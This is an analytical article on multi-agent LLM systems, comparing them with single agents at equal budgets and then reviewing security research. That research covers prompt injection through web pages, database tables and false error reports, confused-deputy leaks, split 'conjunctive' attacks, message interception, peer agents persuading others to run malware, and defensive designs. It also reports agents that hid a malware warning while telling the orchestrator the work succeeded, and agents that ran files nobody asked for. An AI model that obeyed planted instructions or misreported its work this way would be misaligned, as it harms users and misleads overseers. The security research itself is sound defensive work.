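At every budget except the smallest, the single agent was either the best system or statistically indistinguishable from it. At 500 thinking tokens, it answered 39.0% of questions correctly on average, compared with 38.0% for debate and 37.6% for the sequential group. At 100 tokens, debate led 37.0% to 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because no system could produce useful reasoning with so few tokens.

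With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a budget of 500 tokens, the debate and sequential groups each scored 66.0% on one set of questions, while the single agent scored 60.0%. Tran and Kiela found that the single agent's visible reasoning stopped well short of the requested budget, while the groups produced more of it because they called the model several times. The budgets were therefore probably unequal in practice. With the two open models, the single agent led at 500 tokens, averaging 32.5%, compared with 29.4% for the sequential group and 28.7% for debate.

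Tran and Kiela also offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything that a single agent has in its history, and *M* the messages that a group makes out of *C*. A result from information theory called the data processing inequality says that processing information can't add to what it reveals about something else:

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

Here *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent with the full history could write the messages to itself and then do anything that an agent given only the messages could do. The lowest error rate achievable from the full history is therefore never higher than the lowest achievable from the messages.

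The theorem assumes an ideal reader. A real model may overlook a detail in a forty-page document, so it could do better with a good summary than with the full text. Tran and Kiela represent this by replacing *C* with a degraded version, after which the inequality no longer guarantees that the single agent has more information. They therefore expect groups to become competitive when the material is long or full of distractions. The theorem also assumes that the messages contain only information the single agent already has, so it doesn't rule out gains for agents that find different information, as in the finance tasks.

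Other comparisons mostly had similar results. Ishfaq and Melo summarise earlier work in which simpler systems generally did better at equal cost. In one case, a fixed pipeline without agents achieved some of the best open-source results on a set of software bugs, at lower cost. In another, asking a model the same question several times and choosing the best answer often matched or outperformed multi-agent designs. But Tran and Kiela's ensemble, which works similarly, was one of their weaker designs, perhaps because dividing a small budget left each agent too little for reasoning.

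Coding agents seem to work especially poorly together. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* quotes the computer scientist Diyi Yang as saying that the best ones "lose nearly half their capability" when they work in pairs. Sun and colleagues measured about as large a loss for their weakest models.

A fair comparison needs more than equal budgets. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* cites a proof by Ao and colleagues that if two systems differ in their tools, the documents they retrieve or the length of their transcripts, nobody can tell whether a difference in results comes from better organisation or from more information. The paper's own experiment used one model, Claude Opus 4.6, and gave all five arrangements the same information. The arrangements estimated probabilities for 100 events on a prediction market and couldn't search the web.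 All the events were resolved after the model's training data ended.

The experiment did not hold total compute fixed, and two of the arrangements gave the best accuracy for the compute they used. However, no difference between any two arrangements remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When every agent sees the same information, the way they are organised may have too small an effect to detect with 100 questions.

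### More tokens, better results

Anthropic has reported good results from using several agents, but without equalising the computing budgets. According to Epoch AI, its research system, Claude Research, coordinates several copies of Claude. Tran and Kiela report that Anthropic, in its 2025 account of the system, attributed much of the advantage of using several agents to the extra computation.

This is consistent with the equal-budget results. A customer who needs a thorough answer may be happy to pay for a group that uses several times as many tokens and finds more. A group is also a practical way to use a large budget, because its agents can work in parallel. However, the account weakens any claim that cooperation itself produced the improvement, because a single agent with the same budget might have improved too.

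Developers sometimes mix strong and weak models in one group to save money. Kim and colleagues tested this on BrowseComp-Plus. Centralised groups that mixed models scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than groups using only the stronger model. Mixed decentralised groups scored 2.0 points higher, but that difference is too small to mean much with 100 tasks. Mixed centralised groups did slightly better, by two to five points, with the weaker model as orchestrator and the stronger one as sub-agents than with the roles reversed.

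### When extra agents pay

Adding agents is most likely to be worthwhile when a task divides into independent parts, a single agent often fails at it, and a correct answer is worth much more than the tokens cost. The finance tasks met the first two conditions. Whether they met the third depends on how much a mistake would cost.

If cost is proportional to turns, a centralised group costs 3.85 times as much as a single agent, or an extra 2.85 single-agent runs per finance question. The group answers 28.2 more questions correctly in every hundred, so each additional correct answer costs about ten single-agent runs. A bank would pay that to assess a merger, but a firm probably wouldn't pay it to sort its email.

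For about the cost of one group run, the bank could instead have a single agent make four separate attempts. If the attempts were independent, at least one would be right 82% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the group. The true figure would be lower because real attempts tend to fail on the same questions, and someone would still have to recognise the right answer among the four. Software often comes with tests that can do this, but a merger assessment usually doesn't.

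Using several agents can be worthwhile for speed even when it doesn't improve accuracy, as when the toaster firm sends five web agents to five different sites. When the firm warns customers about a recall, each step needs the result of the one before, as in making the diorite wall. A single agent is probably better for that task, unless the firm needs to keep its customer records away from any agent that reads the web.

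## Why does connecting agents give an attacker more to attack?

An agent that reads the web can't leak customer records it has never seen, but it can send a message to an agent that has access to them. Each link between agents gives an attacker another place to feed text into the system and another way to reach the system's permissions. The harm depends on what the links can carry, and a carefully divided group can be safer than a single agent that does everything.

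### Where an attacker can get in

A single agent exposes its user's request, its model and its tools to attack. *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) examines a multi-agent system part by part and finds that a group exposes more of each, as well as parts that a single agent doesn't have.

| What a group adds | What an attacker could gain |
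|---|---|
| More agents reading outside content | More chances to plant instructions, including with the agent that resists them least |
| Messages between agents | A route to agents that never read outside content |
| Shared memory | Influence over every agent that later reads a poisoned entry |
| Agent identities | Tasks and data meant for another agent, by posing as it |
| Delegated permissions | Access beyond the task, if a sub-agent has more than it needs |
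| The orchestrator's routing decisions | Work that the orchestrator sends to an agent the attacker controls |

A stranger can reach the toaster firm's records agent only because it takes requests based on what the web agent has read. He et al. observe that most existing frameworks let an agent act on a message without checking it first. When the agents run on different servers, an attacker on the network could also read or rewrite their messages in transit.

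He et al. leave out memory because its design varies so much between systems. Chu cites a 2025 attack that planted false entries in an agent's memory just by sending it queries. Its 98.2% success rate measures how often the entries got into memory, not the harm they did afterwards.

Identities and permissions are linked because an agent usually proves what it may do by presenting a credential. Some credentials work for whoever holds them, so an attacker who steals one from any agent can use it elsewhere. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists this threat alongside overly broad permissions for sub-agents, which can let one compromised agent cause damage well beyond its task. If several agents share a login, the firm may also be unable to tell afterwards on whose behalf one of them acted.

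Dividing work among agents can also remove a safeguard. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a tool call that one agent fills in and another runs. The second agent may not know that one of the values came from an untrusted web page, whereas a lone agent would at least have the page in its history. A person asked to approve the work may see only the first agent's plan, not the payments or database changes that other agents will make. Nguyen and colleagues had a generative AI model propose about 1,700 threats, then reduced them to 193 with an expert's help, so their list is better for finding possible attacks than for judging how common they are.

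### Entry and damage

If an attacker has an independent 2% chance of compromising each of ten agents, the chance of compromising at least one is 18.3%. The formula is the same as for errors in parallel parts.

This calculation applies only to agents that an attacker can reach. If two of the ten read outside content and nobody can feed text to the other eight directly, the chance of getting in is about 4%. The agents are also unlikely to be compromised independently. If all ten run on the same model and read the same page, the same text will often work on many of them. The chance of at least one compromise is then closer to 2%, but a successful attack will often compromise several agents at once.

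The damage depends on which permissions the attacker can reach from the compromised agent. Suppose the group has ten permissions worth stealing, one per agent:

| Arrangement | Chance that the attacker gets in | Average number of permissions lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten agents with no links | 18.3% | 0.20 |
| Ten linked agents, each a route to all the others | 18.3% | 1.83 |
| One agent with all ten permissions and a tenth of the reading | 2% | 0.20 |
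| One agent with all ten permissions and all the reading | 18.3% | 1.83 |

Linking ten separate agents makes the average loss about nine times as large. But a single agent that did the same reading with the same permissions would lose just as much as the linked group. Whether a group is more dangerous than a single agent therefore depends on which single agent it is compared with.

Attacks also don't always spread across links. If a compromised agent can get each of the other nine to misuse its permission only 30% of the time, a single break-in gives the attacker the use of 3.7 permissions on average instead of ten. But the table leaves out the extra ways in that links create, such as forged messages and poisoned memory.

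### The office as a graph

The three office agents each have different permissions:

| Agent | Reads strangers' text | Can open customer records | Can send email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web agent | Yes | No | No |
| Records agent | No | Yes | No |
| Email agent | No | No | Yes |
| All three, linked | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A reviewer who checked the agents one at a time would find nothing wrong, since none of them can both open the records and send email. To find the problem, the reviewer has to draw the system as a graph and follow the arrows from each place where a stranger can write. Here the arrows run from the web page to the web agent, then to the records agent, the email agent and whoever receives the email. Removing any arrow would stop the theft but also the recall, because the records agent needs the dates and the email agent needs the list.

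*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which an orchestrator directed a database agent and an email agent. The database had a public table and a private one containing employees' social security numbers, and the database agent could open the private table only when the user had permission. The attacker had no such permission but could put text into the public table, for example by filing a customer complaint. When a user with permission asked a harmless question, such as which department Mark worked in, the database agent could read the planted text, fetch the private numbers, and tell the orchestrator to have them emailed to the attacker.

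The researchers ran this 3,000 times on each of five models from 2025, and counted a success only when the right data reached the attacker's address. Depending on the size of the database and how much the attacker knew about it, GPT-4.1 mini leaked the data about once in every four to nine runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash once in nine to 20, and GPT-4.1 once in 17 to 56. The reasoning model o4-mini leaked it once in 3,000 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. But Claude Sonnet 4 occasionally leaked data in a version without an email agent, where the planted text was an instruction to copy the private numbers into the public table. Its resistance may therefore have depended on the email address looking suspicious.

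A strong orchestrator did little to protect a weak database agent. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini in the other roles, the data leaked once in every 6 to 16 runs. The database agent had reworded the planted instruction, so the version that reached the orchestrator showed no sign of an attack.

Adding agents didn't consistently make leaks more likely. When Naik and colleagues added a report agent and a calendar agent that the attack didn't need, GPT-4.1 mini leaked about as often as before, and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked less than half as often. This fits the graph, where an extra agent helps an attacker only if it provides a new way in or a useful permission.

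Naik and colleagues warn that even a leak rate of one in 500 could expose a 100-person company's data within five days. Their estimate assumes that each person asks one question a day and that every question brings up the planted text. Even under those assumptions, the chance of a leak by the fifth day would be about 63%.

### The confused deputy

David C's phrase "confusable deputy" comes from a classic security problem, the confused deputy, in which somebody tricks a program into misusing its authority. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem in terms of a set *R* of permitted pairs, each consisting of somebody and something they may access. An agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a target for a user and

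(user, target) ∉ *R*, but (agent, target) ∈ *R*

For example, an employee who can't open the HR database asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent has access to the database, so it looks them up. It should have used the employee's permissions instead of its own.

That rule wouldn't protect the toaster firm. The manager who asked for the recall emails has permission to see the customer list, as the person who asked about Mark's department did. The request to send the data elsewhere came from a stranger, but an agent that checks only the manager's permissions will find nothing wrong.

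*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar case. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only permission to read. One of the emails contains text requesting a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the job was read-only, much as the web agent dropped the end date of the recall. The finance agent then makes the payment with a valid credential. The payment system can check who is calling, but it can't detect that the request came from an email.

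An attacker who controls an agent with few permissions can send a forged message to an agent with more, as *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes. The attack works if the receiving agent doesn't check whether the sender had the authority to make the request. Ordinary software can have this problem too. It is harder to prevent with agents because their decisions depend on the wording of a prompt and can vary from run to run, and because authority in a group is spread over several people, agents and services.

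### Harmless parts that combine

An attacker may be able to learn a secret by combining answers from several agents, without tricking or compromising any of them. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a contractor asks a company's payroll agent for the highest salary in the AI research department, then asks the HR agent who earns the most there. The company might allow either answer separately, but together they reveal one person's exact salary. A filter that checks each agent's answers individually would let both through.

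In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) split an attack between the user's request and a compromised agent. In their simulation, a client agent divides a request into parts and sends each to a remote agent, as a travel assistant might with questions about flights, hotels and the customer's account. The attacker adds a harmless-looking key to the request and hides a template in one remote agent's instructions. The attack should work only if the part with the key reaches the agent with the template.

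The researchers compared runs with neither half, the key alone, the template alone, and both. They counted a run as a success if the compromised agent printed a marker word that never appears in normal output, so the attack did no actual harm. A simulated router decided where each part went. For a part about the customer's account that contained the key, the chance of reaching the compromised agent was

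α + ρ, up to a maximum of 1

where α is the usual chance for account questions and ρ is the extra pull of the key. With both halves present, the attack on GPT-5 mini succeeded in 22% of runs when the key had no pull, 51% when ρ was 0.4 and 73% when it was 0.8. Neither half alone succeeded in more than 5%.

Checking each part separately fails because the dangerous text doesn't exist until the remote agent combines them. The word in the request and the template in the agent's instructions are both harmless on their own, so a filter on either one finds nothing wrong. Another company may run the remote agent, and then nobody else can inspect its instructions. Testing the agent with sample requests probably won't help either, because the tester doesn't know which word triggers the attack.

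Arif and colleagues tested several programs that classify text as safe or harmful, including versions of Meta's Llama Guard. These caught a fair share of simple attacks but far fewer once the researchers optimised the routing and the placement of the two halves. This may be partly because the marker word gives the programs little to detect, and a real theft might leave more evidence in the output. Restricting the agents' tools lowered the success rate on GPT-5 mini only from 73% to 62%, though an agent doesn't need tools to print a word.

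On three smaller models, the optimised attack succeeded in 60% to 65% of runs on average, about twice as often as before optimisation. Arif and colleagues report that false activations stayed "near zero", but their results show that the template alone set off the marker in up to half of runs. Testing the compromised agent by itself could well have exposed that template.

The attacker in this experiment also has a lot of control, with a template hidden in one agent and the ability to add text to the user's request. The researchers set the pull of the key, so 73% is the success rate for an attacker who has already found a very effective word. The experiment doesn't show how hard it would be to find such a word in a real system.

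### Agents that belong to different organisations

If the toaster firm hired another company's web agent, it couldn't read the instructions or logs of the agent most exposed to strangers. Ko and colleagues list seven problems that arise or get worse when agents have different owners:

| Challenge | Example |
|---|---|
| Unvetted groups | An agent with hidden malicious behaviour joins a temporary team |
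| Collusion | Agents from two companies hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text |
| Conflicting incentives | An agent withholds information to favour its owner |
| Drift through self-tuning | Agents that learn from each other all pick up a corrupted goal |
| Lost provenance | False data crosses from one company to another, and neither company's logs show the whole route |
| Context bypass | Two permitted answers add up to a forbidden one, as with the salaries |
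| Confidentiality and integrity | A medical service that works only on encrypted data can't prove that a patient altered its prescription |

Lost provenance is probably the most serious problem for the firm. If the hired agent passes on the stranger's comment as part of the recall notice, the firm's logs would show a summary from a trusted supplier. The comment itself would appear only in the supplier's logs, which privacy rules or contracts may keep closed. The companies may also have no common authority to confirm each agent's identity, which makes impersonation easier.

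*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations by who can act. An organisation that runs all the agents can change any of them. When several organisations share a platform, each depends on rules they have agreed on. On the open internet, there may be no common rules. The firm could stop using the hired web agent in any of these situations, but it could repair the agent only if the firm itself ran it.

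Ko and colleagues want developers to pause large-scale deployment across organisations until protections against all seven problems are in place. This is a lot to ask when they offer only imagined scenarios and no experiments. Some of the problems don't require agents with different owners. Both agents in the salary example belong to the same company, and the person who forges the prescription is the patient.

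### Dividing a system to protect it

The obvious alternative to the three office agents is one agent with all three tools, and it might well be worse. The stranger's comment would enter the same history as the customer records, with no handoff at which anything could stop it. Dividing the work creates places to put limits, though the original office didn't use them. Reid and colleagues recommend several controls that the firm could use to rebuild it:

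- The web agent reads the recall notice and fills in a form with a model number, a start date and an end date. Ordinary software rejects anything that isn't a valid date or a model the firm sells.
- The records agent gets only the completed form. It can look up who bought that model between those dates, and it passes on a reference to the list instead of the list itself.
- The email agent writes the warning with placeholders for names and addresses. It sees neither the web page nor the customers' details.
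- Ordinary software fills in the placeholders and sends the emails, but only to the customers on the list.

The form has no field for the stranger's instructions. Even an attacker who completely controlled the web agent could only submit a false model number or false dates, so the worst result would be a warning to the wrong customers. That could still do harm, but the customer list would stay private. The form also helps when the end date is left out by accident, because the software can send back a form with an empty field.

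The protection depends on keeping the form narrow. If the firm added a field explaining the recall, the email agent might need to read it, and a stranger's words could travel through the system again. The software would still limit who receives the emails, but the stranger could change their content, perhaps by adding a link to a fraudulent website.

Permissions can follow the same principle. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), an agent can pass on some or all of its authority to another agent but can never add to it:

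sub-agent's permissions ⊆ permissions of the agent that delegated the task

In the invoice example, the orchestrator had permission only to read, so it couldn't have authorised a payment. The rule works only if the finance agent has no permission of its own to make payments. The rule also leaves the orchestrator with the most authority, since it must have permission for both the customer search and the mailing to assign them. The firm should therefore show its orchestrator the completed form and never the web page.

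The rebuilt agents have much less to decide. An ordinary database query could do the records agent's job, and Reid and colleagues advise developers to consider a fixed workflow before using an autonomous agent. The firm also loses some flexibility, because a recall notice covering two batches with different dates wouldn't fit the form and a person would have to handle it.

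## Will one agent carry out another agent's harmful request?

In a system without such limits, the last protection is that the receiving agent may refuse. Experiments show that models often comply with harmful requests from other agents, even though developers train them to refuse such requests from users. In the best-known result, all 18 models tested ran malware when a peer agent asked them to. However, the experiment changed the wording of the request as well as the sender, so it is weaker evidence of misplaced trust between agents than it seems.

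### Malware by three routes

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, gave agents access to a computer's command line and tried to make them install a program that would let an attacker control the machine. The request could arrive by three routes:

- *Direct:* The user typed it.
- *Retrieved documents:* The researchers hid it in a document, where a human reader wouldn't see it. An honest user then asked an ordinary question, and the agent found the document while looking for the answer.
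- *Peer agent:* One agent found the hidden request in a document and passed the command to a second agent, which had access to the command line.

The malware was real but ran only on isolated virtual machines. With the most effective prompts, users who asked an ordinary question still got the answer they expected, so they would have had no reason to suspect anything.

Two figures circulate for the peer route, 82% and 100%. They come from different versions of the paper:

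| Route | Earlier version: share of 17 models that ran the malware | Current version: share of 18 models that ran it at least once | Current version: share of all attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 41.2% | 94.4% | about 74% |
| Retrieved documents | 52.9% | 83.3% | about 58% |
| Peer agent | 82.4% | 100% | about 81% |

The current version drops one small Llama model and adds GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This change explains little of the increase, because 13 of the 16 models in both versions ran the malware for a peer in the earlier version and all 16 did in the current one. The number of attempts matters more, because the earlier version gives one result per model and route, while the current one uses six prompts and counts a model as vulnerable if any of them works. If each prompt independently worked 40% of the time, at least one of the six would work 95% of the time.

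Counting any success is reasonable for a security test because an attacker can keep trying, but it makes the routes look more alike than they are and doesn't show how often a given request would succeed. The last column of the table comes from the prompt-by-prompt results in the paper's appendix, which cover 108 combinations of model and prompt for each route. By this measure, a peer's request worked only slightly more often than a direct one.

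The earlier version also described a steady rise in vulnerability from direct requests to hidden documents to peer agents. In the current version, peer agents are still the most effective of the three, but hidden documents are the least effective.

### Which models peers can persuade

The small average difference between direct and peer requests hides a large one among the models that were hardest to attack directly. The table shows how many of the six prompts worked on some of the models:

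| Model | Direct | Retrieved documents | Peer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The four models with the lowest direct scores, shown in the first four rows, ran the malware in 6 of 24 direct attempts and 18 of 24 attempts through a peer. The other 14 models ran it in 74 of 84 direct attempts and 70 of 84 through a peer. Some of the four models' increase could be chance, because models picked for low scores on one test tend to score higher on the next, but a rise from 25% to 75% is probably too large for chance alone. The peer route therefore matters most for models that are good at refusing users.

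The peer attack works only if the first agent passes the command on and the second runs it, so either agent could be responsible for a failed attempt. The second agent's willingness to run a command it receives is therefore at least as high as the 81% in the first table.

### The peer's request was not the same request

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply looser rules to other agents than to people. They kept the agents' internal structure the same in all three tests and argue that trust between agents was therefore the only relevant difference.

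The two tests differed in at least two other ways. In the direct test, each prompt combined the command with a message pressing the model to run it, and that kind of pressure can itself be a warning sign. In an example from the peer test, the first agent sent only the command. The second agent may have complied because the request looked more innocent, regardless of who sent it. Having a human user send the bare command would have tested this explanation.

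The agents' standing instructions also differed. All of them said to work "efficiently and securely", but the second agent's instructions added that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations. If it then does what another agent asks, it is following its developer's description of the job. That is still a security problem, but a developer could fix it by rewriting the description, whereas fixing a general tendency to trust other agents would probably require new training.

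Even without a second agent, the model sometimes ran requests it had identified as malicious. It did so in 11 of the 80 direct attempts that succeeded. Lupinacci and colleagues describe a design flaw in which "capability implies permission", meaning that an agent with a tool for an action assumes it is allowed to take that action.

### Attacks disguised as error reports

Besides their findings, sub-agents need to send an orchestrator status reports on whether they succeeded and, if not, what went wrong. The orchestrator uses these reports to decide which agent to call next. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) attacked systems through these reports.

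In the experiments, an honest user asks the system to read a file or web page that an attacker has written. The content imitates an error message in which the attacker claims that the system must run a program before it can read the file. The sub-agent that opened the file reports this error as its result. The orchestrator takes it for a genuine technical problem and asks the agent that runs code to solve it. The attacker's false claim reaches the orchestrator only through one of its own sub-agents.

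The researchers tested this on three frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with few changes to the default settings. AutoGen offers several ways of choosing which agent acts next, and they tried three. The attack in the table used a web page that led the system to download a second file. Each figure comes from 60 runs, made up of ten runs for each combination of three kinds of false error and two ways of phrasing the user's request. The last row shows how often the systems ran malicious code when the user openly asked for it:

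| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |
| Open request, average of all systems | 0% | 6% | 37% | 41% |

Systems running on GPT-4o never carried out the open request, but they executed the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of runs when it arrived behind a false error. The Gemini models never refused the open request, so their results show little about whether a group of agents can get around a refusal.

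The paper's summary gives average success rates of 45% to 64% for this attack, but the scores for individual models average 49% to 77%. The mismatch is mostly in the AutoGen results, where the averages for the web attack and for a version using a local file seem to have been swapped. Simpler web attacks succeeded less often. When a single page contained both the false error and the malicious code, AutoGen systems ran the code in about 20% of runs.

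The attack is a prompt injection by the usual definition, since the agents follow instructions hidden in content they read. Triedman and colleagues distinguish it from prompt injection, partly because three published injection templates worked in at most 1% of runs. A false error was far more effective than those templates, but other injections might also have worked.

The attack can also work without an orchestrator to mislead. In AutoGen's Round Robin setting, the agents take turns in a fixed order, with no orchestrator choosing who acts. The attack worked at least as well there for three of the four models. It may be enough for the agent that runs code to get a turn after the false error enters the conversation.

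### When one agent refuses and the group complies

In some logged runs of these experiments, one agent recognised the danger but the group ran the code anyway. In one AutoGen run, the agent that writes code refused to produce anything malicious. The agent that reads files then wrote a malicious program itself, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it.

In a CrewAI run, the orchestrator judged that running the file might be unsafe and decided to find a safe way to read it. It practised on a harmless file it had created. It then identified this as the wrong file, went back to the one the user wanted and ran it. In several other CrewAI runs, the coding agent noticed the code was malicious and wrote warnings next to it, but told the orchestrator only that its work had succeeded. The orchestrator then told the coding agent to run the code.

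This last case resembles the "information withholding" that Cemri and colleagues found in ordinary failures. The coding agent had the one fact that could have stopped the attack and left it out of its report. A refusal by one agent protects a group only if the others learn of it and treat it as a reason to stop. A system built to work around obstacles may instead give the refused job to another agent.

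Triedman and colleagues do not say how often these cases occurred, so the cases show only that a group of agents can override a refusal. They also report a case in which the user asked about a harmless file. After finishing that task, the agents explored the folder containing the file and ran a malicious file that nobody had mentioned.

Stealing data took more steps than running code and worked less often. In CrewAI, attacks using web pages with instructions to collect a user's personal details and send them to the attacker succeeded in 3% to 27% of runs. The rate was highest when GPT-4o played every role. A better orchestrator may be more dangerous here because its skill at completing long plans also helps it complete the attacker's plan.

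### Changing the messages without controlling an agent

An attacker may be able to influence an agent by intercepting its incoming messages, without planting content for it to find. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can only read and alter the messages on their way to one agent. In this attack, called Agent-in-the-Middle, a separate language model reads each intercepted message, writes an instruction suited to the conversation, and adjusts its approach after seeing how the target responds. The agents keep their original instructions and tools.

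The attack had two kinds of goal. One was to make the group refuse to help with anything. The other was to make it do something specific, which meant altering the letter of a multiple-choice answer or adding an unwanted function to a program. The function listed the names of a user's files, but the attacker presented it as a routine check. The table gives success rates for AutoGen groups running on GPT-4o:

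| Structure | Altered biology answer | Added function in code | Refused biology question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of three agents | 93.1% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Tree of six | 40.7% | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| All-to-all group of three | 43.9% | 96.3% | 94.9% |
| Four agents with random links | 51.5% | 82.6% | 89.2% |

The structure made a large difference only when the attacker wanted to alter an answer. The other agents could see that an altered answer was wrong, and in an all-to-all group they could object. In the code attacks, the extra function didn't stop the program from working, so the agents had less reason to remove it. He and colleagues suggest this is why those attacks worked so well.

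They conclude that chains are especially vulnerable and that two-way discussion helps, but discussion seems to help only if it continues after the attack. In the all-to-all group, the success rate for altering biology answers rose from 43.9% to 95.3%, slightly above the rate for the chain, when the attacker intercepted messages to the last of the three speakers instead of the second. In the tree, the rate rose from 40.7% to 67.4% when the attacker intercepted messages to an agent on the upper level instead of the lower one. An agent's place in the speaking order can therefore matter as much as the pattern of links.

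In the all-to-all group, the attacker's most persuasive instructions altered the biology answer 43.9% of the time, compared with 13.6% for weakly worded ones. All the other figures are for the most persuasive instructions.

He and colleagues also attacked MetaGPT and ChatDev. They added the unwanted function to MetaGPT's programs at least 75.7% of the time, whichever agent's messages they altered. In ChatDev, altering messages to the chief executive or chief product officer agent never worked, while altering those to the technology officer or programmer agent worked 45.4% to 69.3% of the time. ChatDev sets a goal and an expected output for each phase, so the agents planning the product could not add a function to the code. MetaGPT's product manager agent doesn't write code either, but the attack through that agent still worked at least 90% of the time. Limiting what each phase can produce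 seems to have blocked part of the attack, although ChatDev's designers set those limits for a different purpose.

### Comparing six kinds of attack

Each of these studies chose its own attack and definition of success, so their percentages don't show which attack is worst. Comparing attacks requires a benchmark that runs several of them on the same systems. Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, built one with 300 attack cases in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. They tested ten models in systems of four agents with different jobs.

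| Attack | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Adds an instruction to the user's request |
| Impersonation | Adds a claim that someone in authority made the request |
| Indirect prompt injection | Adds an instruction to a tool's result or other outside content |
| Byzantine agent | Alters one agent's instructions so that it gives wrong or senseless output |
| Colluding agents | Alters the instructions of agents so that they pursue a harmful goal together |
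| Contradicting agents | Alters the instructions of two agents with similar jobs so that they give conflicting information |

The first three attacks also work on a single agent. The others assume that the attacker already controls at least one agent, so the interesting question is whether the other agents go along with it. The number of successful attacks may not show this, because if the attacker gives a compromised agent a harmful tool and the agent uses it, the attack may succeed without persuading any other agent.

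The benchmark compares three ways of arranging the agents: an orchestrator is in charge, the agents take turns in a fixed order, or whichever agent is working decides which one takes over. Because everything passes through an orchestrator, it could stop an attack at a single point, but Triedman and colleagues' results show that it can also direct the attack to the agent best able to carry it out. Kavathekar and colleagues, who published the work at the ACL conference in July 2026, conclude that multi-agent systems are "highly vulnerable" to these attacks.

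The benchmark also includes 100 harmless tasks, which are used to calculate an Effective Robustness Score that combines safety with usefulness. A system that refused every request would block all 300 attacks but be useless. A system can also look safe because it isn't competent enough to complete an attack. Gemini 1.5 Flash never refused Triedman and colleagues' open requests for malicious code, so its 2% rate in MetaGPT probably reflects an inability to finish the steps rather than caution. A combined score penalises both kinds of system. Developers would still need to see safety and usefulness separately, because a bank and a news site could reasonably accept different trade-offs.

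### Why agents comply

The most common explanation is that developers train models to be helpful and follow instructions, and Lupinacci and colleagues argue that safety training concentrates on requests from people. A model might then learn to refuse a suspicious user but not a suspicious agent. This would explain why the models that were best at refusing users lost most of their advantage when the request came from a peer. But the experiment didn't examine how the models were trained, and the difference in wording between user and peer requests could produce the same pattern.

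Another explanation is that agents can't check where a message came from. In the Agent-in-the-Middle attack, the target can't tell the attacker's instructions from other agents' messages. If agents could verify who sent each message, that attack would become much harder. The false errors would still work, because a real sub-agent sends the report and the attacker writes only the text inside it. An agent therefore needs to know where a message's content came from as well as who sent it.

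Agents also remove warning signs when they rephrase a request. In the toaster recall, the web agent can see that the stranger's request is in a comment, but the records agent may see it only as a line in another agent's summary. The bare command in Lupinacci and colleagues' peer test had lost its suspicious message in the same way, as had the database agent's reworded instruction in the study by Naik and colleagues.

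Rephrasing can also remove the attack. Lupinacci and colleagues repeated their tests on three models with a more limited tool, which could only check whether another computer was reachable. The malicious command was attached to that computer's address. All three models still ran the command when it came directly or from a document, but none did in the peer test, because the second agent picked out the address it needed and ignored the rest. This result doesn't fit the idea that agents trust whatever a peer sends them. When the researchers used a tool that could also start other programs, the peer attack worked on all three models.

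These explanations can all be true at once. To separate them, researchers would have to send the same model the same words and vary only the label that identifies the sender as a user, a document or another agent. They could then keep the label fixed and vary the wording. If compliance changed with the label, training or the agents' job descriptions would be the likely cause, but if it changed with the wording, the greater concern would be what agents leave out when they pass requests on.

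### How far the results carry over

The models in these experiments are old by the field's standards. Triedman and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and the newest models in Lupinacci and colleagues' tests date from 2025. *TAMAS* appeared at a 2026 conference, but its first version, which already covered ten models, dates from November 2025. Newer models may be better at refusing. In tests by He and colleagues, groups using stronger models resisted the attack better, though a stronger model was also a more effective attacker. However, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's better resistance to direct attacks gave them little protection against attacks from a peer agent.

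Whether an agent carries out a harmful request can depend more on the set-up than on the model. In tests by Lupinacci and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 ran malware at another agent's request with four of the six prompts. In Naik and colleagues' 3,000 runs with an email agent, the same model never leaked the private data. The tasks were very different, so neither result shows how safe Claude Sonnet 4 is in multi-agent systems generally.

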